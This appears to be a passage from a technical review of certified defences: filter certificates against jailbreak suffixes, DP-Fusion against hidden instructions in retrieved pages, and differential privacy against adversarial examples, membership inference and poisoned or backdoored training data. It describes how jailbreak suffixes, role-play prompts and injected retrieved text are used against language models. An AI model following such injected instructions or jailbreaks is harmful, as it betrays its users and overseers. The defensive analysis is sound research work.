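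The low threshold accounts for much of the difference between the image radii and the smaller ones for ImageNet classifiers. If the filter flags half of the noisy copies, a majority rule certifies a radius of zero, while a threshold of 0.0046% certifies 3.91σ.

The threshold also affects a comparison with MMCert, an earlier defence that classifies random subsets of the words and image patches. Delattre and colleagues report that MMCert certified none of 100 memes when it kept half of each input, because it often removed the clue that made the combination hateful. However, the average flagged share in that test was 12%, so the memes cannot all have been below 0.0046%. The test must have used a higher threshold for MMCert, so it does not show that MMCert would fail under the rule used for hybrid smoothing.

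Certification took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100 graphics card. In MM-SafetyBench, a more general set of 1,680 text and image prompts, just 7.5% of the examples were harmful only when text and image were combined. For those examples, the average certified values were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

### Do real attacks fit within the budgets?

The automated attacks that made this problem widely known append about 20 tokens to a prompt. Erase-and-check covers all suffixes of that length if its budget is at least 20 and its filter recognises the original request. Hybrid smoothing covers none of them at its main setting of 25% noise and 10,000 draws. At that setting, even a filter that flags every copy can be certified against at most five appended tokens, because the noise too rarely hides six at once. More noise raises this limit but makes the filter less reliable.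 When the noise replaced every token in the suffix region, the average budget rose to eight tokens, but the share of memes with a certificate fell from 71% to 41%.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning five black pixels white changes an image by 3.87 in ℓ2 norm, more than the average certified radius of 3.76.

An overall percentage would depend on which attacks it includes. Many attackers write a new prompt, such as a role-play that leads the model to ignore its rules. Such a prompt may differ by more than a few tokens from every request the filter flags, in which case none of these certificates applies to it.

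### Limiting the influence of untrusted text

When the hostile text comes from a web page or a retrieved document, it can have any length, but the application usually knows which passage it is. The defence can then limit the influence of the whole passage instead of counting altered tokens. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, do this with differential privacy. Two inputs are neighbours if they differ only in whether they contain the labelled passage. For each token of the reply, the method

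1. calculates the model's probabilities for the next token without the passage,
2. calculates them again with the passage,
3. mixes the two, giving the second as much weight as a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence from the first allows, and
4. draws the next token from the mixture.

Thareja and colleagues designed this mainly to rewrite documents without revealing names and dates, but the same limit applies to instructions hidden in a retrieved page. Unlike a filter certificate, the limit covers the generated text, and it bounds the probability of any outcome, including a reply that follows the hidden instructions.

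The bound weakens as the reply gets longer, because the divergences of successive tokens add up. Let D be the total divergence of order 2 and q the probability of an outcome without the passage. The passage can then change that probability by at most √(q(1 − q)(e^D − 1)). With one untrusted passage and a divergence limit of 0.01 per token, the following bounds apply to an outcome that would otherwise have a probability of one in a million.

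| Length of reply | D | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 0.13% |
| 900 tokens | 9 | 9% |

The passage can shift the probability of a one-token answer, such as yes or no, by at most five percentage points. The guarantee is weak for long replies. Thareja and colleagues report ε between 16 and 66 for replies of up to 900 tokens, and an ε of 16 allows a probability to grow by a factor of almost nine million.

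DP-Fusion resisted hidden instructions much better in testing than its proof guarantees. An attack planted in one of several retrieved passages succeeded at least 90% of the time against undefended models and never succeeded against DP-Fusion with limits of 0.001, 0.01 and 1 per token. At a limit of 1, D reaches 100 after 100 tokens, and the bound no longer rules anything out. The zero success rate at that setting was measured on one kind of attack, and a different attack might succeed.

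The method also cannot distinguish hostile from useful influence. In the document experiments, Thareja and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the original document better. Perplexity was 1.03 with the full document and 1.46 with the sensitive words removed. DP-Fusion scored between 1.42 and 1.46, so at its strictest setting it did about as well as a model that never saw those words. An assistant answering a question from a retrieved page needs that page to influence its answer, so a strict limit would suppress the answer along with the attack.

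## Does training a model privately make it resist adversarial examples?

Private training does not guarantee that a model resists adversarial examples. In experiments, some privately trained image classifiers have been easier to fool than ordinary ones and others harder, sometimes with the same privacy guarantee.

### Two counterexamples

A perfectly private classifier can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. For instance, a classifier could add up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and output "dog" if the sum is even and "cat" if it is odd. This rule ignores the training data, so its ε and δ are both zero, but an attacker can change its answer on any image by changing one value by 1, the smallest change an image file allows. If the values could be any real numbers, every classifier that uses more than one label would have some images whose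 label flips under an arbitrarily small change.

A useful model can also be private without being robust. If a clinic installs a public image classifier and never trains it on patients' records, the model reveals nothing about those records. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, cite an ordinary ImageNet classifier whose accuracy drops from 76% to 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

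A robust model can also have no privacy. Suppose a classifier stores every training photograph and gives each new image the label of the closest one. Anyone who obtains the model also obtains the photographs, but its owner can still apply randomized smoothing. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) notes that Cohen's certified radius holds for any base classifier. The smoothed model's predictions can therefore be certified as robust even though the model has memorised its data.

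### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually train models privately with DP-SGD, which modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) calls DP-SGD the state of the art and names Google and Meta among its users. Google has also released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy.

1. The algorithm draws a random batch of training examples.
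2. For each example, it computes the gradient, which shows how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example.
3. It clips the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divides by the batch size.
5. It multiplies the result by a learning rate and changes the weights by that amount.

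This σ scales the noise added to the gradients, which is separate from the noise added to images in randomized smoothing. After clipping, one example can change the gradient sum by at most C. Since the noise has standard deviation σ times C, the privacy of a step depends on σ but not on C. Composition gives the total ε and δ for the whole training run, and post-processing extends the guarantee to anything anyone does with the finished model.

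The learning rate does not affect the guarantee either. Two models trained with different values of C and different learning rates can therefore have the same ε but differ greatly in robustness.

### Private models that were easier to fool

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. The private version used σ = 1.3 and C = 1, giving an ε below 5 at δ = 10^−6. They attacked both versions with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps that each increase the model's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. The table gives accuracy in percent after 40 steps.

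| Largest change per pixel (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 60.9 |
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The gap was less than 3 points without an attack and almost 20 at 0.1. The private network was also less accurate on accidentally altered images. Its accuracy averaged 74.7% across 31 common corruptions, such as blur and fog, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network.

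On CIFAR-10, the private network was already 11 points less accurate without an attack, so Tursynbek and colleagues compared estimated distances to the nearest decision boundary instead. The distances were about 11% shorter for the private network.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) tested two small MNIST networks with a wider range of settings and attacks. One of the attacks was the boundary attack, which starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping it misclassified. It needs only the model's predicted labels, not its gradients.

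The table shows the percentage of 1,000 correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded within an ℓ2 distance of 1. With ordinary training, it succeeded on 19.1% of images for the custom network and 27.5% for LeNet, an older design.

| Noise σ | Custom network, C = 1 | Custom network, C = 10 | LeNet, C = 1 | LeNet, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 19.5 | 17.0 | 38.0 | 41.2 |
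| 1.3 | 21.6 | 86.9 | 38.5 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 22.6 | 98.3 | 36.3 | 65.2 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 93.6 | 40.9 | 91.5 |

Boenisch and colleagues report σ and C instead of ε. Their batch size and number of passes over the data were close to those of Tursynbek and colleagues, so σ = 1.3 should again give an ε below 5.

In each row with noise, the networks have the same privacy guarantee, but their robustness varies widely. Adding noise makes little difference when C = 1, but it makes the custom network fail on nearly every image when C = 10. Most of this damage therefore comes from the choice of C rather than the level of privacy.

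The noise in each step is ten times larger at C = 10 than at C = 1. Boenisch and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250 images. Under the standard algorithm with σ = 2, the noise alone would move each weight by about 0.44 over the whole run at C = 10, compared with 0.044 at C = 1.

With a small C, clipping alone still raised the attack's success rate on LeNet from 27.5% to 38.0%. For the custom network, the results at C = 1 were mixed. At σ = 1.3, the private version was about as easy to fool as the ordinary one within a distance of 1, but harder to fool within a distance of 2, where the attack succeeded on 70.9% of images instead of 83.2%.

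### Why some private models looked safe

Tursynbek and colleagues had also found settings where privacy seemed to help. At large values of C, accuracy under a strong one-step attack levelled off as the attack grew, and it levelled off at a higher value when C was larger. They suggested that gradient noise might help the model find a more robust solution.

Boenisch and colleagues reproduced this pattern with PGD on the custom network at C = 10. With σ at 2 or 3, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. But the boundary attack succeeded on 98.3% and 93.6% of images at these same settings, so the networks were not robust.

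The likely cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. The private networks had more gradients that were exactly zero, and their other gradients could be very large. In one layer of the custom network, gradients ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training. PGD uses gradients to choose each step, so it can stall when they are zero or numerically unstable.

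Boenisch and colleagues then deliberately chose settings that produced masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses gradients, needed an ℓ2 change of 1.34 to reach a 100% success rate against a private network with σ = 2 and C = 5, but only 1.20 against the ordinary network, so the private one appeared more robust. But the boundary attack fooled the private network on 95.3% of images within a distance of 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary one.

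An attacker may not need the private model's gradients. Adversarial examples that Boenisch and colleagues made for ordinary networks often fooled private ones too, and examples transferred better from ordinary to private networks than the reverse.

### The same privacy with more robustness

Bu and Zhang argued that earlier experiments had used poor settings. They took a large network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, with ε = 2 and δ = 10^−5. They tuned C and the learning rate twice, once for accuracy on unaltered images and once for accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 2/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

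| Largest change per value (ℓ∞) | Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | Private, tuned for accuracy | Ordinary, tuned for robustness | Private, tuned for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.6 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 89.7 |
| 2/255 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| 4/255 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 53.6 | 68.9 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 39.6 |

When both models are tuned for accuracy, the private one is more fragile, as in the earlier experiments. When both are tuned for robustness, the private one does better under every attack in the table, although it is almost 5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

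The learning rate alone can produce most of this difference. In another test at ε = 2, raising it from 1/64 to 1/2 increased the private model's accuracy on unaltered images from 89.5% to 92.7%, but reduced its accuracy at 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. Boenisch and colleagues made nearly the same change when they raised C, because the noise added to the weights in each step is proportional to C times the learning rate.

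Bu and Zhang explain the gain in robustness with a simple model. One class of points forms a compact cluster and the other is spread out, and training can only shift the straight boundary between them. The boundary with the fewest errors lies close to the compact cluster, because few of that cluster's points are far from its centre. An attack of a fixed size can then push many of these points across the boundary, so the most robust boundary lies further from the cluster.

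In ordinary training, the spread-out class has a larger total gradient and moves the boundary towards the compact cluster. Clipping limits how far each point can move the boundary, so it stays nearer the robust position. This happens even without noise, so in this model the extra robustness comes from clipping rather than the privacy guarantee.

The private model's advantage over ordinary training is less certain than it appears in the table. Bu and Zhang tuned both models for changes of 2/255, and the private one leads by only about one point at that size. Its larger lead at 4/255 might shrink if the ordinary model were tuned for 4/255.

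All their attacks also used gradients, so a boundary attack would be a useful check for gradient masking. Their results show no clear sign of it, since multi-step attacks worked slightly better than single-step ones and accuracy fell to 1.2% at a perturbation size of 16/255.

A developer copying the method also has to count the privacy loss from the search. Each trial run on the private data adds to the total ε, so the total exceeds the ε of the final run unless the search uses public data.

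Training the whole network gave much worse results. Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a pre-trained ResNet-18 to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, without searching for robust settings. Under PGD at 2/255, accuracy was about 1% with or without privacy. Under an ℓ2 attack, the private model at ε = 2 was 47.0% accurate and the ordinary one 66.9%. This gap of 20 points was wider than the 12-point gap on unaltered images, so this private model was more fragile.

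### Evidence from 2026

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyze the effect of DP-SGD noise mathematically and prove an upper bound on the error under attack. The noise accumulates in the weights along directions unrelated to the classes, which an attacker can use to change the output. One term of the bound grows in proportion to the noise and to the square root of the number of training steps, and another grows with C. The growth with C fits the damage that Boenisch and colleagues saw at C = 10. But an upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so it does not prove that a noisier model is always more fragile.

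Their experiments don't settle the question either. At ε = 3, PGD with changes of up to 4/255 reduced accuracy from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. These results include no comparison with an ordinary network, which can also lose nearly all its accuracy under such an attack. On synthetic data, Xu and Chen varied the noise, and more noise increased the error under attack for some groups of examples but not all.

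Bu and Zhang used a pre-trained network, and Xu and Chen tested how well one works when the private data differs from the public data. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain similar kinds of photographs, so features learned from one work well on the other, but private data may look quite different from any public dataset. Xu and Chen imitated this difference by rotating the CIFAR-10 images for private fine-tuning and testing. Without an attack, a pre-trained ResNet was 91% accurate on unrotated images, 66% at a rotation of 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees.

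*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) still cited results on both sides. Tursynbek, Boenisch and their colleagues found private models fragile, while Bu and Zhang found that they can be robust. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear whether the same settings would matter for a language model such as VaultGemma.

### Both guarantees in one model

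Robust training is awkward to combine with private training because it usually adds altered copies of each example, and the model can learn more about the original from each copy.

Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, developed StoBatch, a system for training private models with certified robustness without DP-SGD. It adds Laplace noise to each training image once, before training begins, and also to the first hidden layer. Adversarial examples made from the noisy images are private by post-processing, so the network can train on them without using the originals again. StoBatch protects the labels by adding noise to the part of the training objective that contains them. Each example stays in one fixed batch, which keeps the total ε from growing with the number of training steps.

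StoBatch certifies its predictions much as PixelDP does, using noise in both the image and the hidden layer. If the image noise certifies a change of size κ and the hidden-layer noise certifies one of size φ, composing them gives a joint radius of κφ ÷ (κ + φ) for the same relative lead.

Combining the two sources of noise does not always increase the certified radius, although Phan and colleagues present it as an advantage. Suppose there are two labels, and each source alone gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and certifies a radius of 0.2. With those scores, the joint radius is only 0.1. StoBatch multiplies the scores from the two sources, which gives 0.81 and 0.01. The top label's larger lead brings the radius back to 0.2, so the second source adds nothing to the certificate.

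Wu and colleagues developed a simpler method, DP-CERT, that barely changes DP-SGD. For each training image, it makes several copies with Gaussian noise and computes a gradient for the original and every copy. If DP-SGD clipped these gradients separately, an image with four noisy copies could change the sum by up to 5C instead of C, and the same ε would require five times as much gradient noise. DP-CERT instead averages the five gradients and clips the average. The image can still change the sum by at most C, so adding the copies doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

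After training, DP-CERT applies ordinary randomized smoothing, which is post-processing and so doesn't weaken the privacy of the training data. Training on noisy copies prepares the network for the smoothing noise, as the training noise does in PixelDP. Wu and colleagues found that standard private training without such changes gave weak certificates.

They also tested adversarial copies in place of Gaussian ones, and extra terms in the training objective that penalise different outputs on the original and its copies or reward larger certified radii. On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT certified up to 2.5 times as many images as the leading earlier method at the same privacy level. This ratio does not show how useful the certificates are, since an increase from 4% to 10% would give the same ratio as one from 30% to 75%.

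Other certified defences have since used gradient averaging over altered copies. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses it with 50 copies per image to improve the accuracy of private models that it certifies against backdoor attacks. Computing a separate gradient for each example is already slow, and the copies multiply this work.

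In Bu and Zhang's experiments, privacy reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, their model was 93.4% accurate without privacy and 90.5% accurate at ε = 2. Under PGD at 4/255, accuracy fell from 83.1% without privacy to 75.6% with it. For a pair of models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the drop under attack was much smaller, from 71.2% to 70.5% at an ℓ2 size of 0.5. These figures measure resistance to particular attacks and are not certified accuracies. Bu and Zhang also trained only the last layer of the pre-trained network, so the loss of accuracy may be larger when a whole network is trained both privately and robustly.

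### The privacy cost of adversarial training

Making a model robust without private training can expose its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) studied membership inference, where an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If the training set consists of a clinic's diabetes patients, an attacker who correctly identifies someone's record as part of it learns that the person has diabetes.

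Song and colleagues tested six defences against adversarial examples. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a position paper on conflicts between safety goals, all six made membership inference more successful than against an undefended model. The position paper also cites figures of 19% and 95% from Boenisch and colleagues. These are success rates for the boundary attack, which tests robustness, but the position paper mistakenly reports them as a rise in membership-inference success caused by DP-SGD.

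The usual explanation is that adversarial training makes a model fit its training examples more closely, because the model has to give the right answer on each example and on every nearby version of it. The model then behaves differently around training examples than around new ones, and an attacker can look for that difference.

According to Tursynbek and colleagues, Hayes proved in 2020 that adversarial training can either increase or reduce the risk of membership inference, depending on the number of training examples and the size of the changes made to them.

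Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, used adversarial examples to detect whether a record was in a model's training set. They counted the steps an attack needs to turn the record into an adversarial example, and found this count to be a reliable clue to membership. This is plausibly because a model is often more confident on examples it has trained on, so an attack needs more steps to change its answer.

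A similar conflict affects defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data, such as a person's face, from a model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found that recent defences work because they unintentionally make the model rely on features that small changes to the input can disrupt, so they improve privacy but reduce robustness. The paper proposes a training method that lets a developer choose the balance between the two.

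DP-SGD limits membership inference even when the model is also trained adversarially. At ε = 2 with a negligible δ, an attacker who starts with even odds can be at most 88% sure that a record was in the training set. This limit applies to every record and to any attack on the finished model, including the step-counting method of Xue and colleagues.

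## Does private training protect against poisoned data?

Private training protects a model as long as the attacker controls only a few training examples. Differential privacy limits how much changing one training example can affect the trained model, so it also limits the effect of a poisoned example. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. At typical settings on CIFAR-10, a certificate covers a few dozen poisoned photographs out of 50,000. The largest certified shares so far are 2% to 3.5% of the training set, on the much easier task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7.

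### What k poisoned examples can do

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on emails that its users report. A spammer can change k of the training examples and wants one particular email to get through. Private training is random, so the spammer can only influence the probability that the filter catches the email. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a limit on that influence, which holds even if the spammer knows the whole training set and the algorithm, as long as the random noise stays secret.

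Their proof assigns every trained model a cost C ≥ 0, which the attacker wants to make small. Here the cost is 1 if the filter catches the email and 0 if it doesn't. Write J(D) for the average cost over the noise when the company trains on dataset D, which in this case is the probability of catching the email. If training is ε-private and D′ differs from D in at most k examples, then

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

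For one changed example, the argument matches the one for PixelDP's stability bound, with the training set replacing the image and the cost replacing the score. Integrating the privacy inequality gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′). For k examples, the proof changes them one at a time, and each change loosens the bound by a factor of e^ε. Under pure differential privacy the cost needs no upper limit, so the bound also covers an attacker trying to steer the model's weights towards a chosen target.

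A second bound, for negative costs, implies that an attack can multiply the probability of missing the email by at most e^(kε). For a filter that catches the email 90% of the time without an attack, the table shows the lowest probability of catching it that the two bounds together allow.

| ε | 1 poisoned example | 10 poisoned examples | 100 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.9% | 88.9% | 72.8% |
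| 0.1 | 88.9% | 72.8% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 72.8% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

The guarantee depends only on the product kε. The filter is guaranteed to stay above 50% while kε is below 1.61, which allows 16 poisoned examples at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 1. At ε = 2, a fairly strict setting for a neural network, the proof does not rule out a single poisoned example taking the filter below 50%.

If δ is above zero, the cost has to be bounded and the guarantee is slightly weaker. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, the bound for this filter reaches zero at 12 poisoned examples, while under pure privacy it never does. The difference hardly matters here, because the bound under pure privacy is already down to 0.0015% after 11 examples.

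Ma and colleagues also attacked private models to see how close an attacker can get to the damage the bound permits. They chose which examples to poison by rules of thumb, then adjusted those examples by gradient descent, keeping the values within the normal range to make them harder to spot. The attacks worked once they poisoned enough examples, but they did less damage than the bound permits. Either private training protects better than the proof shows or a stronger attack exists, and the experiments don't show which.

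### From an average to one prediction

The 72.8% in the table is a probability over training runs, so a company that trains one filter may still get a bad one. To certify a particular answer, the company has to train many models with fresh noise, let them vote, and check that the top label wins by a large enough margin. Randomized smoothing does the same with votes over noisy copies of an image.

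As with PixelDP's noisy runs, the privacy guarantee only has to hold for each of these models individually, not for the ensemble. If each model has ε = 0.15 at δ = 10^−5, a thousand of them trained on the same data have a combined ε of about 7 at the same δ. Publishing all thousand would therefore expose the training examples much more than publishing one.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues produced certificates of this kind for models trained with DP-SGD. According to Rose and Oprea, the work's main improvement was in group privacy. Each step of DP-SGD draws a random batch, so a poisoned example can affect only the steps that draw it. Accounting for this sampling across all k poisoned examples together gives a better guarantee than applying the single-example bound k times.

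However, their theorem wrongly assumed that several poisoned examples could shift the gradient sum no further than one can, when r of them can shift it r times as far. Aman Saxena and colleagues corrected this in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May 2026, but the corrected bound is loose. Suppose ten training images are poisoned and each batch includes any given image with probability 0.26%. Then 97.5% of batches contain no poisoned image, 2.5% contain one, and about 0.03% contain more. The corrected bound treats every batch with a poisoned image as if it contained all ten, so noise with σ = 3 counts as if σ were 0.3.

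Xie and colleagues, also in 2023, studied the same link between privacy and poisoning in federated learning, where many parties train a model together without pooling their data. The guarantee depends on what counts as one change. Neighbouring datasets differ in one example under instance-level privacy, and in everything one participant contributes under user-level privacy. A malicious hospital with 1,000 records counts as 1,000 changes at the instance level, so with ε = 0.01 per record the factor e^(kε) is about 22,000. At the user level the same hospital counts as one change, so with ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. User-level privacy requires more noise because it has to hide everything the hospital contributes.

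### Voting without private training

The most common certified defences against poisoning add no noise to training at all. They limit how many models a poisoned example can reach.

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, assigns each training example to one of N parts by a fixed rule, such as a hash of its content. It trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing an example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 90 of 100 models vote "dog" and 10 vote "cat", an attacker who adds or removes 39 examples can at most narrow the vote to 51 to 49, and the answer is still "dog". Replacing an example can change two votes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for up to 19 replacements.

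Bagging trains each model on k examples drawn at random from the full set of n. A model is safe if its sample, or bag, contains no poisoned example. With m poisoned examples and draws with replacement, the chance that a bag contains at least one is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

Rose and Oprea show that the top label is certain to stay ahead exactly when its lead in vote share is more than twice this probability. The share of the training set that bagging can certify therefore depends mostly on the size of the bag. Here is that share for two sets of vote shares.

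| Examples per bag | Votes split 90% to 10% | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.69% | 2.28% |
| 100 | 0.51% | 0.69% |
| 200 | 0.26% | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.07% |

A model can learn something about handwritten digits from thirty images, but it needs many more to learn about photographs. This is why certified shares are much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

DPA's certificate is deterministic because the defender trains all N models and counts every vote, whereas bagging needs a statistical confidence bound because the defender can train models on only some of the possible bags. *Run-Off Election* (2023) distinguishes the two groups of methods this way and reports better certificates than either against attackers who may insert, delete or modify images.

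Both methods formally satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0. Picking one of DPA's 100 models at random gives δ = 0.01 for an added or removed example, and drawing a bag of 100 from 60,000 images gives δ ≈ 0.0017 for a replaced one. With these values, PixelDP's condition gives the vote counts above. These guarantees give the people in the dataset almost no privacy, because a model may memorise all its training examples. They still work well against poisoning, because an example that enters few models can change few votes, even if those models memorise it completely.

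### Privacy profiles

A single pair (ε, δ) describes DP-SGD poorly for the same reason it described Gaussian noise poorly in PixelDP. The f-DP curve would be exact, but it is hard to calculate for thousands of training steps with random batches. Saxena and colleagues therefore use the privacy profile δ(ε), which gives, for each ε, the smallest δ that makes the algorithm (ε, δ)-private. They allow negative as well as positive values of ε.

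Let p₁ be the vote share of the top label and p₂ that of the runner-up. The label is certified against every attack that the profile covers if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

Each term is a lower limit on a probability after the attack. Applying the privacy inequality to the outcome "dog" gives p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₁′ + δ(ε), where p₁′ is the new share of dog votes, and solving for p₁′ gives the first term. The same steps for the outcome "anything but cat" give the second. If the two limits add up to more than 1, then p₁′ + (1 − p₂′) > 1, so p₁′ > p₂′ and "dog" still beats "cat". Each term can use the value of ε that makes it largest. Negative values correspond to applying the inequality to "not dog", a step that PixelDP skipped, which made its certificate weaker.

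The profile is equivalent to the f-DP curve, which is at every point the highest of the straight lines that the pairs (ε, δ(ε)) define:

f(α) = max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − δ(ε) − α).

With this formula, the certificate's condition becomes f(1 − p₁) + f(p₂) > 1, the f-DP condition Lyu and colleagues proved for Adaptive Randomized Smoothing.

The practical advantage is in composition. For each training step, a program can tabulate the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio between the clean and the poisoned run. These log ratios add up across steps, so the program convolves their distributions and computes the profile from the result. The steps can be of different kinds, such as thousands of DP-SGD updates followed by noise on a test image. Saxena and colleagues used Google's open-source privacy library for this.

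Treating additions and removals separately also strengthens the certificate. An attacker with ten changes can divide them between additions and removals in eleven ways. A single guarantee that covers all eleven cases must lie below the curve for each one and also be convex, which lowers it further. Checking each case separately avoids that loss but requires R + 1 checks for R changes. For each case, the analysis uses the actual probabilities that a batch contains zero, one, two or more poisoned examples. The resulting certificate is the best possible given only the vote shares and the noise.

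### How many poisoned examples DP-SGD can certify

Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, with σ = 3, a clipping limit of 1 and an average batch size of 128. The certificates cover poisoning of the fine-tuning images but not of ImageNet. They observe that, at these settings, one training step behaves much like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ divided by the sampling probability.

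This makes the size of the certificate easy to estimate. On CIFAR-10, the sampling probability is 128 ÷ 50,000, so one step corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 1,172, and each added or removed image shifts the result by at most 1. Eight passes over the data take 3,125 steps, which together are as informative as a single step with a standard deviation of 1,172 ÷ √3,125, or 21. Cohen's formula then gives a certified radius measured in images instead of pixel values. For vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 1.28 × 21 = 26.9, so the vote is safe against up to 26 added or removed images, or 0.05% of the training set. If 1,000 models all agreed, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be 51 images. Longer training reduces the radius. At the 90% vote share, it falls to 19 images after 15 passes.

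The same approximation gives an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10^−5, which is much stronger privacy than most private image classifiers aim for. If a defender knew only this ε and δ and applied ordinary group privacy, the certificate would cover 10 images instead of 26.

In the experiments, the profile certified higher accuracy than Liu and colleagues' method, and accuracy at a given number of poisoned images fell as training went on. Saxena and colleagues also compared DP-SGD with DPA, using 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. DP-SGD takes more computation than DPA because every vote requires another full private training run. The certification can run offline and in parallel, but a user who needs a new certificate after every update to the training data would have to repeat all of it.

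### Poisoned training data and an altered test image

A backdoor attack changes the test image as well as the training data. The attacker might plant training photographs with a small mark in the corner, all labelled "cat", and later add the mark to a picture of a dog. Separate certificates for poisoned training data and altered test images don't cover an attack that combines the two.

With profiles, the defender composes the profile for training with the profile for the test image. If training uses DP-SGD and the test image gets Gaussian noise, the two shifts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the CIFAR-10 example, if the test image gets noise of σ = 0.25 and the attacker can change it by an ℓ2 distance of 0.2, or 0.8 standard deviations, the certified number of added or removed training images falls from 26 to 20.

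For DPA, Saxena and colleagues derive the combined profile in closed form. If the attack reaches R of the N parts and the noise on the test image has profile δ_b(ε), then

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

If R of the N parts are corrupted, a randomly chosen model is corrupted with probability R/N, and the proof assumes the attacker controls that model completely. If the model is not corrupted, only the test noise affects the guarantee. With 100 parts and the same change to the test image, the number of corrupted parts the certificate covers falls from 39 to 21.

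The next table compares the three approaches for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with vote shares of 90% and 10%. It counts replaced images, and each replacement counts as one removal and one addition for DP-SGD and can affect up to two parts for DPA. The privacy column is for one replaced image and one trained model, and the last column adds the test change of 0.2 with σ = 0.25.

| Method | Images per model | Privacy | Certified replacements | With altered test image |
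|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, 8 passes | 50,000 | ε ≈ 0.3, δ = 10^−5 | 13 (0.03%) | 10 |
| DPA, 100 parts | 500 | ε = 0, δ = 0.02 | 19 (0.04%) | 10 |
| Bagging | 500 | ε = 0, δ = 0.01 | 51 (0.10%) | 23 |

Bagging does better than DPA with the same number of images per model, partly because the attacker cannot choose which models get the poisoned images. Against DPA, a careful attacker puts every poisoned image in a different part of the training data. Under bagging, some bags contain several poisoned images by chance, and the extra ones don't help the attacker.

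DP-SGD certifies the fewest replacements, but comparing the methods at equal vote shares favors the other two. Models trained on 500 photographs make more mistakes than models trained on 50,000, so their votes are usually more divided. DP-SGD is the only one of the three whose individual models give the people in the dataset meaningful privacy. Developers who need private training anyway get some resistance to poisoning from it, but there is little reason to choose it for that protection alone.

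An attacker may also be limited to small changes in each training image, such as a faint pattern. The defender can then add noise to the images before training with DP-SGD. If the attacker changes one image by half the noise's standard deviation, the distributions of its clean and altered versions overlap by about 80% once noise is added. Saxena and colleagues prove that δ(ε) for a training step then falls to about 20% of its former value.

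### Noise on the data instead of the training

Rose and Oprea later published a more general framework that puts all the randomness in the data. It makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, so the algorithm doesn't have to be private. Their defence draws a bag of training examples, adds noise to the images, may flip some labels at random, trains a model, and classifies a noisy copy of the test image. It repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote.

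Their attacker has four separate budgets:

- the number of training examples that change,
- how far each of those images may move,
- whether their labels may change too, and
- how far the test image may move.

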